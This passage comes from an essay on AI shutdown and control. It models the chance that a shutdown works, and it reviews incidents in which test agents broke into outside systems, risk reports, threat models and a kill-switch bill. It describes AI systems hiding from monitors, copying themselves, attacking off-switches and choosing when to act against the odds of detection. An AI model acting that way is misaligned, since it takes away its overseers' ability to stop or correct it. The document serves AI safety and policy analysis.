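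Accounts of how smoothly the replacement went conflict. Michael said that Maven had switched months before September and that its users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had an interest in saying it went well. Several sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude until early October, including in operations against Iran (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*).

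On either account, the Pentagon kept using during wartime a product it had officially labelled a security risk. The label is weak evidence of what officials feared, since the dispute was over contract terms and nobody had accused Claude of sabotage. If officials had believed Claude was feeding them false targets, they would probably have removed it within days. But they would then have faced all at once the disruption they instead spread over seven months.

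### One bad update

The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 suggests how much a sudden stop can cost. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate, fewer than 1% of the total. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. The insurer Parametrix estimated the largest American companies' direct losses at $5.4 billion.

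Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its losses at $500 million, or $100 million a day. That is five times the largest daily fine in the kill-switch bill. Rival airlines recovered faster, partly because Delta had trouble restoring the system that matches crews to flights. How much the same fault cost each company therefore depended heavily on how it had prepared.

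The comparison may overstate the cost, because switching off an AI wouldn't leave millions of computers needing repair. But Delta still employed people who knew how to run an airline, and an operator that relies on AI may not have people who can do the AI's work, so the comparison may also understate the cost.

### Losing influence without a rebellion

The hospitals could in principle hire pharmacists again. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that whole societies could pass the point where such a reversal is realistic, even if no AI rebels or seizes power.

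Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of votes and consumer choices, and partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that neglects its citizens too badly risks strikes, lost revenue and an army that won't obey. If AI can do nearly all of this work more cheaply, governments and companies can manage without most people's cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live off oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

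Competition makes it hard to stop using AI. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that limits AI fears falling behind its rivals. When people lose influence in one area, they also become less able to protect themselves in another. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits lobbying against laws that would protect those workers, and AI-written media may shape what voters want. In such a world, an off-switch could go unused without anyone disabling it, because the institutions that controlled it could not function without the AI and would no longer have much reason to listen to people who wanted to switch it off.

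Some critics reply that AI that faithfully serves its users would warn them and help them organise against the trend. But a user who understands the danger may still lose out by acting alone, just as a fisherman who knows the sea is being overfished loses income if only he catches less. Faithful AI could help users negotiate a common limit, but only if those who profit most from having no limit agreed to it.

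A second objection is that people can have influence without being useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments seek their support because they vote and own property. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and human judges and police enforce their rights. It is unclear how well those rights would last if nearly everyone were in the same position.

Sienicki and Sienicki accept that disempowerment could come about gradually, but argue that handing over decisions is not enough to establish it, because people may keep the right to overrule the AI, other ways to do the work, and institutions able to change the arrangement. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how all of these would stop working. Kulveit and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism, but not yet evidence that the loss would be permanent. The Pentagon case suggests that it might not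 be, since the military replaced an AI it had built into its most sensitive systems.

One way to limit the handover would be to let AI complete tasks, such as driving a car, but not govern society. This is a sound limit on authority, since a self-driving car doesn't decide where its passenger should live. It gives less protection against dependence, because an AI that performs enough tasks can be as hard to stop as one with formal power. If AI drove every ambulance, bus and delivery lorry in a city where few people still had a licence, the mayor would hesitate to switch it off even though it governed nothing.

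### Competing suppliers, older models and rehearsals

The best reason to think that operators will still be able to switch an AI off without serious disruption is that customers can usually get another one. Michael said it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to rely on a single model, whoever made it, and the department now uses several. With a second supplier already approved and connected, the next removal should take much less than seven months. In June, users who lost Fable 5 could go back to the model they had been using the week before.

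These fallbacks work best when one customer loses one model. Suppose two suppliers each serve half of a market and could each serve 20% more customers than they do now. If one stops, the other can take on only a fifth of the stopped supplier's customers. An older model will also lack capacity if its developer has already moved its chips to the new one.

A second AI also does not help if the reason for stopping applies to both. Two models trained by similar methods may share a fault, and a worldwide halt of the kind that Barnett and Scher want governments to prepare would stop the substitutes as well. The Pentagon replaced Claude with competing models. To be able to stop all of them, it would need people and ordinary software that could do the work.

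Fallbacks also decay unless people use them. Netflix has long used a program called Chaos Monkey to shut down its own servers at random, so that engineers build services that survive the loss. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to test their continuity plans at least once a year, and to have tested plans for leaving the technology suppliers they rely on for critical work.

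There is much less public evidence of anyone rehearsing the loss of an AI model. While the Pentagon relied on a single model, it had no alternative to practise switching to. The closest thing to a routine drill may be Anthropic's filter. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, the system sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. This exercises the fallback regularly, but only for some requests, and both models come from the same company.

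In a proper drill, the hospitals would switch the AI off for an hour on an ordinary working day, and staff would work without it. The hospitals would find out in the first year rather than the fifth that new staff couldn't place an order. They would also get a rough estimate of C, which they would otherwise have to guess during an emergency. If drills and a few extra pharmacists kept the cost of a day's stoppage at $500,000 instead of $20 million, the suspicion needed to justify a stoppage would fall from 40% to 1%. But the extra staff cost money every year, and a hospital group without them will look more efficient until it has to switch the AI off.

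## Which failures matter most

Drills, monitors, extra custodians and encryption all cost money, so an operator has to decide which failure to work on first. For a shutdown to prevent harm, people have to notice the danger in time, decide to stop the AI, and use a switch that works. Nothing the AI left behind can carry on the harm either. Call the chances of these four successes N, D, S and R, each worked out on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. The chance that a shutdown prevents the harm is then

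P = N × D × S × R.

Harm that comes too quickly lowers N. Persuasion and dependence lower D, since either can stop people from using a working switch. Copies and successors lower R. Cryptography mainly raises S, although encrypted weights and chip licences also raise R by disabling some copies.

### Why a better switch adds so little

Nobody has measured these chances for a dangerous AI. If, for illustration, N is 0.5, D is 0.7, S is 0.9 and R is 0.8, then P is about 25%. A nearly perfect switch, with S at 0.999, raises P to only 28%. If S stays at 0.9 but people notice the danger 70% of the time instead of 50%, P rises to 35%.

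This is because improving one factor increases P in the same proportion. Raising a factor from 0.9 to 0.999 increases P by 11%, which is less than three percentage points when P is 25%. Raising one from 0.5 to 0.7 increases P by 40%. A factor already close to 1 cannot increase much. Perfect noticing would raise P to 50%, perfect decisions to 36%, and having no copies or successors to 32%, but a perfect switch would raise it only to 28%.

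These ceilings don't account for the effort and computation each improvement takes. Engineers may know how to build a nearly perfect switch, whereas nobody knows how to notice every danger, so a reliable gain of three points might be worth pursuing. But running an AI under homomorphic encryption makes it thousands of times slower, while an hour's drill or a rule about when to pause takes little effort.

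### What the multiplication leaves out

A change to one factor can alter another. Suppose the operator gets the nearly perfect switch by choosing a design that destroys the only key. Staff who know they can't undo a mistake may hesitate, and if that lowers D from 0.7 to 0.6, P is 24%, which leaves the operator slightly worse off than with the original switch.

The factors also tend to rise and fall together, because an AI that is good at hiding is probably also good at arguing and copying itself. Suppose half of all dangerous incidents involve a clumsy AI, with factors of 0.9, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.95, and the other half an evasive one, with factors of 0.1, 0.5, 0.81 and 0.65. The averages are the same as before, but the operator now prevents 76% of the harm from clumsy AIs and less than 3% from evasive ones, or 39% overall. The overall figure is higher than 25%, but it would be a poor guide to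 the cases that frighten people most.

A more serious objection is that S = 0.9 assumes nobody is attacking the switch. A capable adversary attacks the weakest point, so while people miss half of all dangers, an AI that wants to keep running has little reason to attack the switch. If the operator improves everything else so that N, D and R are all 0.95, P should be 77% with the old switch. But the AI can no longer rely on hiding, so it attacks the switch, and if the attack cuts S to 0.3, P falls to 26%, back where it was before the improvements. A cryptographic switch whose S stayed at 0.999 under attack would keep P at 86%.

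So the critics' argument from cash machines, where thieves ignored the encryption because they had easier options, weakens as the easier options disappear.

A switch that is certain to work might also deter an AI from trying anything. Suppose an AI would gain G by succeeding and lose L if people stopped it, compared with behaving well. Trying is worthwhile for it when

(1 − P) × G > P × L.

If G and L are equal, the AI holds back only when P exceeds 50%. A better switch that raised P from 25% to 28% would therefore not change the AI's decision, which depends on whether people will notice and act as well as on whether the switch works. An AI that holds back may just be waiting for better odds. Thieves are easier to deter, because stolen weights that nobody can read are worthless even if nobody notices the theft.

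### What incident records can show

Known incidents are the obvious source of better figures, but the searches that find them can miss some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts that turned out, in August, to contain a fourth case from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

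Ecologists use a similar method to count fish. They mark one catch, release it, and check how many fish in the next catch are marked. If all of them are, few unmarked fish probably remain. By the same reasoning, Anthropic had probably found nearly all the incidents of this kind, but both searches looked for signs of internet access, so both could have missed a failure that left no such signs.

Safeguards can fail quietly too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. For those eleven months, nothing crashed and no victim complained, so there was no incident to record.

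The records therefore give a minimum number of failures and good evidence of how a discovered failure unfolds. They can't show what share of dangers people notice, because nobody can count the ones they missed. They may also leave out successes, since a company that stops an agent within minutes may never publish the story. Gradual dependence on AI hardly appears in them, because no single day's decision looks like an incident.

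The records contain even less evidence about the switch. OpenAI and AISI both stopped their agents with ordinary tools in July, but the agents weren't resisting shutdown. Even ten successful shutdowns in a row would prove little, because a switch that failed in 26% of emergencies would still have about a 5% chance of working all ten times.

### Why the risk is low at present

The four factors matter only if an AI is able to cause a catastrophe and acts in a way that would cause one. Call the chance of that A. The chance of a catastrophe is then

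A × (1 − P).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the danger from misaligned models is low, and much of its case concerns detection. It argues that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and that a model trying to do harm would probably have to try repeatedly, so monitoring would catch at least one attempt. If monitoring has a 10% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, it has about an 88% chance of catching at least one of twenty attempts.

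That reasoning is weaker for harm that takes a single action, where the chance stays at 10%. Anthropic (2025) accepted this in an earlier pilot report, finding strong reassurance against harm that needs long, undetected effort but less against one-off actions. Repetition also doesn't help catch attacks that fall in a blind spot, such as the simulated ones that Anthropic's monitoring missed every time.

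METR, the research group that helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, reviewed the August argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

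Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

In terms of the formula, METR found that A is small, but its finding gives little reason to think that P is high. If A is 1 in 1,000 and P is 25%, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.075%. If more capable models raised A to 1 in 10, P would have to reach 99.25% to keep the risk the same, and if its four factors were equal, each would have to be about 99.8%. An operator whose switch worked nine times in ten could not reach that P, however good its monitoring was. This is the best argument for working on unbreakable switches now, even though other failures matter more at present.

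A may not stay small for long. The central estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, a gap in ability that would have protected people for two years lasts one. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

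It is also getting harder to tell how small A is. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the August report's admission that Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer register improvements in its models. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

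### Who expects which failure

People who rank the failures differently are often picturing different AIs. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares picture a superhuman AI that would act against people only when it expected to win. On that view, N is close to zero, because by the time anyone noticed, the harm would be done or unstoppable. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe does not require such an AI. In their scenario, D shrinks while N stays high, because everyone can see the problem but would lose too much by acting on it.

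R is the most important factor for people who worry most about proliferation, the spread of capable models to anyone who wants one. This is because even a perfect switch controls a dangerous ability only until open models have it too.

AI companies put most of their effort into N. This makes sense for models that still leave obvious traces, and a company can improve a monitor in weeks. But the companies also have a commercial reason to believe that an AI is safe to run as long as somebody is watching it. Anthropic is franker with its investors. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that the company warned them that models could develop too quickly for adequate safety measures.

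Much of the disagreement is about whether dangerous AIs will fail in small ways before they fail in large ones. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, argue that this year's incidents support their expectation of gradual change, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm. They blame the incidents mainly on poor security, and say known precautions would have prevented the failure at Hugging Face. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

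Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of that evidence, because their prediction concerns an AI capable enough to wait until it can succeed. But their argument assumes the AI judges its own chances well. An AI that overestimated itself would act too early and give people a warning. Developers may build several overconfident AIs before a patient one, but nobody knows how many, or whether companies would slow down after the warnings.

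### How the order changes with ability

The figures below are guesses meant to show how the ranking could shift. The last two columns compare P for an ordinary switch with P for one that works 99.9% of the time.

| AI | N | D | S, ordinary switch | R | P, ordinary switch | P, unbreakable switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's agents | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 25% | 28% |
| An AI that can hide and plan for months | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5% | 9% |
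| A superhuman AI | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.015% | 0.15% |

With today's agents, failures to notice a problem or decide to stop the agent matter most, as OpenAI's decision in June to let its test continue suggests. Failures to stop every copy come next, and the copies missed are mostly versions that somebody forgot. Failures of the switch itself matter least because the agents rarely resist it.

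An AI that could hide its aims for months would make noticing a problem even harder, but the switch and the copies would also become major points of failure. Such an AI would have the motive and skill to attack the switch. It would probably also be helping its developer build the next model, which it could use to influence its successor. An unbreakable switch adds 4.5 percentage points here, compared with fewer than three for today's agents and almost none for a superhuman AI. The exact numbers don't matter much. An ordinary switch is good enough for an AI that doesn't resist, and against a superhuman one the other factors are so low that even a perfect switch helps very little.

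Dependence doesn't follow this order, because it grows with years of use as well as with ability. If a decade of reliance cut D from 0.7 to 0.2 for today's agents, P would fall from 25% to 7% even if their abilities stayed the same. For the hospitals that order medicines through an AI, dependence could become the main danger long before anyone builds a system that can hide.

For superhuman AI, the formula gives a reason to look for measures that don't depend on someone noticing. One is Christiano's encrypted box, which is safe by default. Another is the halt that Barnett and Scher want governments to prepare. It would stop the training of such an AI, when what people have to notice is a data centre with thousands of chips.

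## A threat model that fits the AI

OpenAI first saw the break-in at Hugging Face mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that its models had used misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. Better locks and patched software may be enough for a security problem, but misaligned strategies also call for limits on what an AI can do with the access its job gives it.

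### Who or what the operator has to guard against

A threat model for AI needs to include employees, the AI itself, and people the AI has persuaded, as well as thieves and states. It also needs to cover the case where nobody is hostile but the operator can't manage without the AI.

| Threat | What to protect | Access | Time | What a safeguard must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | Weights and chips | A way in from outside, then a copy to work on in private | Hours or weeks while the copying lasts, then no limit | Make stolen weights or chips useless without a key or licence |
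| State | An agreement or export rule that limits AI | Its own chips, laboratories and perhaps factories | Months to years | Stop unlicensed chips and reveal tampering to inspectors |
| Insider | Keys, monitors and the power to stop the AI | Valid passwords and knowledge of the routine | Any moment over years of employment | Require several people for each critical step and record who did what |
| AI acting within its permissions | Everyone and everything its work affects | All the accounts, tools and data its job requires | From under a second to months | Cap the damage it can do before anyone notices, and stop every copy and successor |
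| AI working through persuaded people | The judgment of custodians and staff | Whatever those people can do | Minutes in an emergency, after years of familiarity | Keep some custodians away from its output and fix rules in advance |
| No adversary, only dependence | The ability to manage without the AI | None needed | Years of slow loss, then hours once the AI stops | Keep a fallback working and rehearse using it |

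Cryptography is the main defense against thieves and states, and a quorum helps against insiders. For the other threats, cryptography can only protect other kinds of safeguards, such as a signed limit on an AI's spending.

One attacker can also belong in several rows. The July agents started with a test-taker's access and ended with an administrator's. Axios reports that they also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, another technology company, and into a user's account at a further service. An AI that copies its own weights is stealing them with an insider's passwords. So the operator can't assume that the safeguards in one row will be enough to stop an attacker who starts there.

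### Starting from the accident

Security engineers usually start with an adversary, which makes dependence easy to overlook, while safety engineers start with the accident. In the early 1960s, engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the fault tree while studying the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. A fault tree has the event to be prevented at the top and its possible causes below. An OR gate joins causes when any one is enough, and an AND gate joins them when all are necessary.

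For the hospitals that order medicines through an AI, the top event in a fault tree might be that wards run out of a drug because of the AI's error. An OR gate below it has four branches, of which an unbreakable switch removes only the third: nobody notices in time, nobody decides to stop the AI, the switch fails, or something the AI left behind carries on.

Engineers try to prevent any single fault from causing an accident. The hospitals could add a stockroom count that doesn't use the AI's records, so that an error would go undetected only if both the count and the staff who check the AI's orders missed it. If the staff miss 30% of errors and the count misses 20%, both miss only 6%, if they fail independently.

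Fault trees fit AI badly because they treat failures as chance events, while an AI trying to keep itself running can look for the weakest branch. Security engineers use a variant called the attack tree, which Schneier popularised in 1999. It can label each branch with the effort it takes an attacker instead of its probability. If fooling the monitor takes a week, persuading the custodians takes two weeks and breaking the encryption takes a thousand years, the attacker needs only a week, and stronger encryption doesn't change that. But nobody knows how much effort each branch would take an AI, and the amount may fall with each new model.

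Dependence is awkward for a different reason. It develops without any component failing. A tree drawn in the first year would include staff ordering by hand as a backup. By the fifth year that backup is gone, but nobody has had a reason to redraw the tree.

Engineers also decide in advance on a safe state, the condition a system should enter when something goes wrong. A railway signal turns red when it detects a fault, and a lift's brakes grip the rails if the car falls too fast. For an AI in a research test, the obvious safe state is off. The hospitals' AI is more like an aircraft, which a pilot can't make safe by stopping the engines. It needs an intermediate state, in which suppliers might repeat the last orders a pharmacist approved while staff look for the fault.

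The right way to stop an AI depends on what it was doing. If it stops halfway through moving patients' records between databases, some records may end up in neither. The operator therefore has to define a safe state for each kind of task, including what happens to open orders and scheduled payments. It is also harder to confirm that an AI has stopped than that a lift has, because after stopping one copy the operator still has to establish that no other copy is running.

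### Requirements an operator can test

An operator can turn the threat model into testable requirements. The most useful is probably a limit on irreversible actions, because it works before any alarm goes off. The limit should depend on how long people take to respond. Suppose the hospitals will risk at most $1 million on orders they can't cancel, and overnight they need ten hours to notice an error, decide to stop the AI and shut it down. The AI may then commit them to no more than $100,000 of these orders an hour. If better monitoring and drills cut the response to two hours, the limit can rise to $500,000 an hour.

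Staff can test the limit by running a harmless program that tries to exceed it, including by splitting a large order among many accounts. Deciding what counts as irreversible is harder. Payments and deleted files are clear enough, but an email that leads a supplier to close a production line looks like any other email.

The operator also has to set thresholds for pausing before an alarm occurs. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff could decide to let the test continue because no rule required them to stop it. An operator can test a threshold by sending false signals without warning and counting how often staff pause the AI in time. To show with 95% confidence that the pause fails less than one time in ten, staff need 29 successes in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. With weekly trials, this would take about seven months. Showing a failure rate below 1% would take 299 successes in a row,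 or almost six years, by which time both the staff and the AI would have changed.

Separated custodians, who never read the AI's output, are easier to check. There should be enough of them to stop the AI without help from the custodians who do read it. With a quorum of 5 of 9, at least five should be separated, though if there are only five, one who is asleep or wrong would leave them short of the quorum. A drill can include a skilled persuader who tries to talk the custodians out of acting, and auditors can ask each separated custodian where their information comes from.

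The operator also needs an inventory of weights that lists every version and backup, who can run each one, and which new models the AI has helped to train. OpenAI found a forgotten version six days after reporting that all versions had stopped. To test its search for copies, the operator could have one team hide 20 dummy model files on the network and ask another to find them. If the second team finds 18, it probably finds about nine in ten files of that kind, though an AI might hide a copy better than the first team hid the dummy files.

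Finally, a timed drill tests these parts together. Timing should run from an unannounced alarm until the last copy of the AI has stopped, with separate times for noticing the alarm, deciding to stop the AI and stopping it. The fallback then has to last as long as a real investigation would. If finding a fault takes three days, a one-hour drill without the AI is a useful start but doesn't prove that the hospitals could manage.

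These tests measure people and equipment much better than they measure the AI, because an AI that recognised a drill could let itself be stopped and resist only a real shutdown.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

A bill before Congress would make part of this American law. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on 23 July. The draft that Lieu's office posted covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

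The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to maintain the ability to stop the model from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The bill doesn't require cryptography, drills, separated custodians or an inventory of weights, and it sets no deadline for completing a shutdown. The department would have to verify that a company had obeyed a shutdown order, but that check would come only after an emergency, too late to fix problems that a drill could have found.

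Four kinds of incident would allow the department to issue an order:

- The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or getting at its own weights without permission.

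Three of these require no harm, so officials could act on a warning sign, which is a strength of the bill. But they would first have to determine that an incident had occurred. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praises the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". In the posted draft, credible risk appears only in the section on what companies should be able to do, not in the one on emergency orders.

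A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. If that period had started when OpenAI's staff found the agents' message board on 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the agents took their first secrets from Hugging Face. Fifteen days may be enough time to investigate an accident, but it is too long to wait for a report that is meant as a warning.

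The bill handles dependence better. When writing the rules, the department would have to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether companies should be able to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI. But the department could consider these fallbacks and then not require them. A company under an emergency order would also have to preserve the weights, which favours pausing the AI over destroying a key. Custodians who used Hedderich's switch after such an order might break the law, since they would leave investigators with a file nobody could read.

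### Whether the bill would have covered Hugging Face

*Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026) reports that the draft bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the breach and eight before OpenAI admitted its part. The breach therefore can't have inspired the draft, though it seems to have prompted the publicity. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the bill as an answer to the breach and to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

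The draft bill probably would not have covered the breach. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* concludes that the breach "may not itself qualify" for a shutdown order. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* says more firmly that the bill would not cover it.

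The exclusion for red-teaming arguably doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and by 11 July the agents were on another company's servers. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, so OpenAI could reply that the test was still running. The exclusion is less likely to cover the agents' earlier behaviour. They first reached the internet in May, during what OpenAI describes as training runs, and training isn't obviously testing.

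Even so, the model that mainly drove the intrusion was for internal use only, and the bill covers systems that a company offers to others. The revenue test, if applied to each model separately, would also exempt every new model in its year of release, because a model can't have earned $500 million in the year before it went on sale. The department could close both gaps, since the bill tells it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year. It could not change the definition of an incident, so only Congress could narrow the exclusion for testing.

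None of the four triggers fits the case of Fable 5 either. People had bypassed its safeguards, but the triggers don't cover human misuse that hasn't yet caused great harm.

Some exclusion for testing is reasonable, because testers provoke bad behaviour deliberately and companies might test less if they had to report every instance they provoked. But many of the known incidents happened during tests. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems during testing, and three companies that Google's Gemini hacked during tests in May. A better rule would exclude only incidents that stay inside the test environment. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill, comes closer to this. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the bill exempts deception only in tests designed to elicit it, and counts loss of control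 even if it does no harm.

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass the bill before the current term ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, the bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

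Attention has moved to broader bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious bills for advanced AI, and H.R. 9917 isn't among them. The strongest, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally, which would cover unreleased models like the one at OpenAI. Carson's organisation, ARI (2026), had joined other groups in September in asking the Senate for such examinations. The act's emergency halts would be available almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

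### An AI that doesn't resist

A law can require a company to have an off-switch but can't bind the AI, which may try to disable it. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable an off-switch. An AI can have a reason to disable its off-switch even if it has no wish to live. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't do so if somebody turns it off.

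Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues (2016) looked for a way round this in *The Off-Switch Game*. In their model, an AI is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to a person. The AI can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. If the person knows U and allows the action only when U is positive, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E is the average over everything the AI considers possible. The better of the other two choices is worth max(E[U], 0).

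Waiting for a person's approval is never worse than acting at once, because the person blocks the bad cases and lets the good ones through. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that an order of medicine is worth 10 to the hospital and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, since the person would stop the bad order. The AI therefore gains by leaving the switch working because it is unsure what the person wants. If it were certain, waiting would gain it nothing.

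People make mistakes, which weakens the result. If the person chooses wrongly a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e. At an error rate of 40%, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting without asking. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the AI does better by waiting only if the person is wrong less often than the AI expects to be wrong itself. An AI that is 99% sure of itself would bypass a person who is wrong 5% of the time, even if its confidence were misplaced.

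The result also assumes that the AI cares about U, the value to the person, and giving an AI that aim is a large part of the alignment problem. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) adds two conditions for any approach in which the AI lets people turn it off. People have to judge well whether to turn it off, and they have to act on that judgment, though they may be tempted to keep enjoying the AI's benefits.

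Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, explores a stranger idea, which other researchers had also proposed, of making shutdown the AI's main goal. Its second goal, if it fails at that, is to do useful work. A weak AI can't shut itself down, so it does the useful work, while an AI that turns out to be more powerful than its makers expected shuts itself down.

The AI would run inside two sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, and an off-button lies just outside it. Any ability that would worry people should give the AI an easy way to reach the button. For example, its makers could set up a website that shuts the AI down after a single visit and tell the AI about it. If the AI gained free access to the internet, it could visit the page and get the shutdown it wants most. To guard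 against manipulation, they could also let the AI reach the button by solving puzzles about human thinking that are easier than manipulating a real person.

If the AI tried to trigger its own off-switch, nobody would have to notice the danger or decide to act, which are two of the weakest steps in an ordinary shutdown. An alarm usually has to detect an AI that may be avoiding it, but this AI would be trying to set it off. This wouldn't protect against a thief, who could retrain the stolen weights to give the AI a different goal.

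Conitzer raises many of the objections himself. The AI might choose a terrible way of shutting down, such as blowing up the world, or first build other AIs to make sure it stayed off. It might spend its time trying to reach the button instead of working, although Conitzer thinks designers could make it give up after a short time. Training might also produce an AI that only appears to want shutdown. Even an AI with the right instructions could delay pressing the button if earlier training had taught it to complete every task it was given.

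Even a design that works could be dangerous if people come to depend on the AI. The AI might fail to reach the button for years, and by the time it succeeded, people might rely on it completely. Conitzer therefore suggests puzzles that an AI either solves immediately or never solves.

He also sets out what a proof of safety would have to assume. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level must be enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test an AI between those two levels before they build a dangerous one. That AI must press the button immediately, and the developers must then stop building stronger AIs. If all of this holds, nobody builds a dangerous AI, because an earlier one will have shut itself down and the developers will have stopped.

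Each assumption could fail. Developers may not foresee every dangerous ability, a new model may jump past the test level, and the AI may not want what its makers intended. The last assumption concerns only people. Conitzer worries that each time the AI escaped and was shut down, they would strengthen the inner sandbox and turn it back on. OpenAI's quick restart of its tests in July suggests this worry is realistic.
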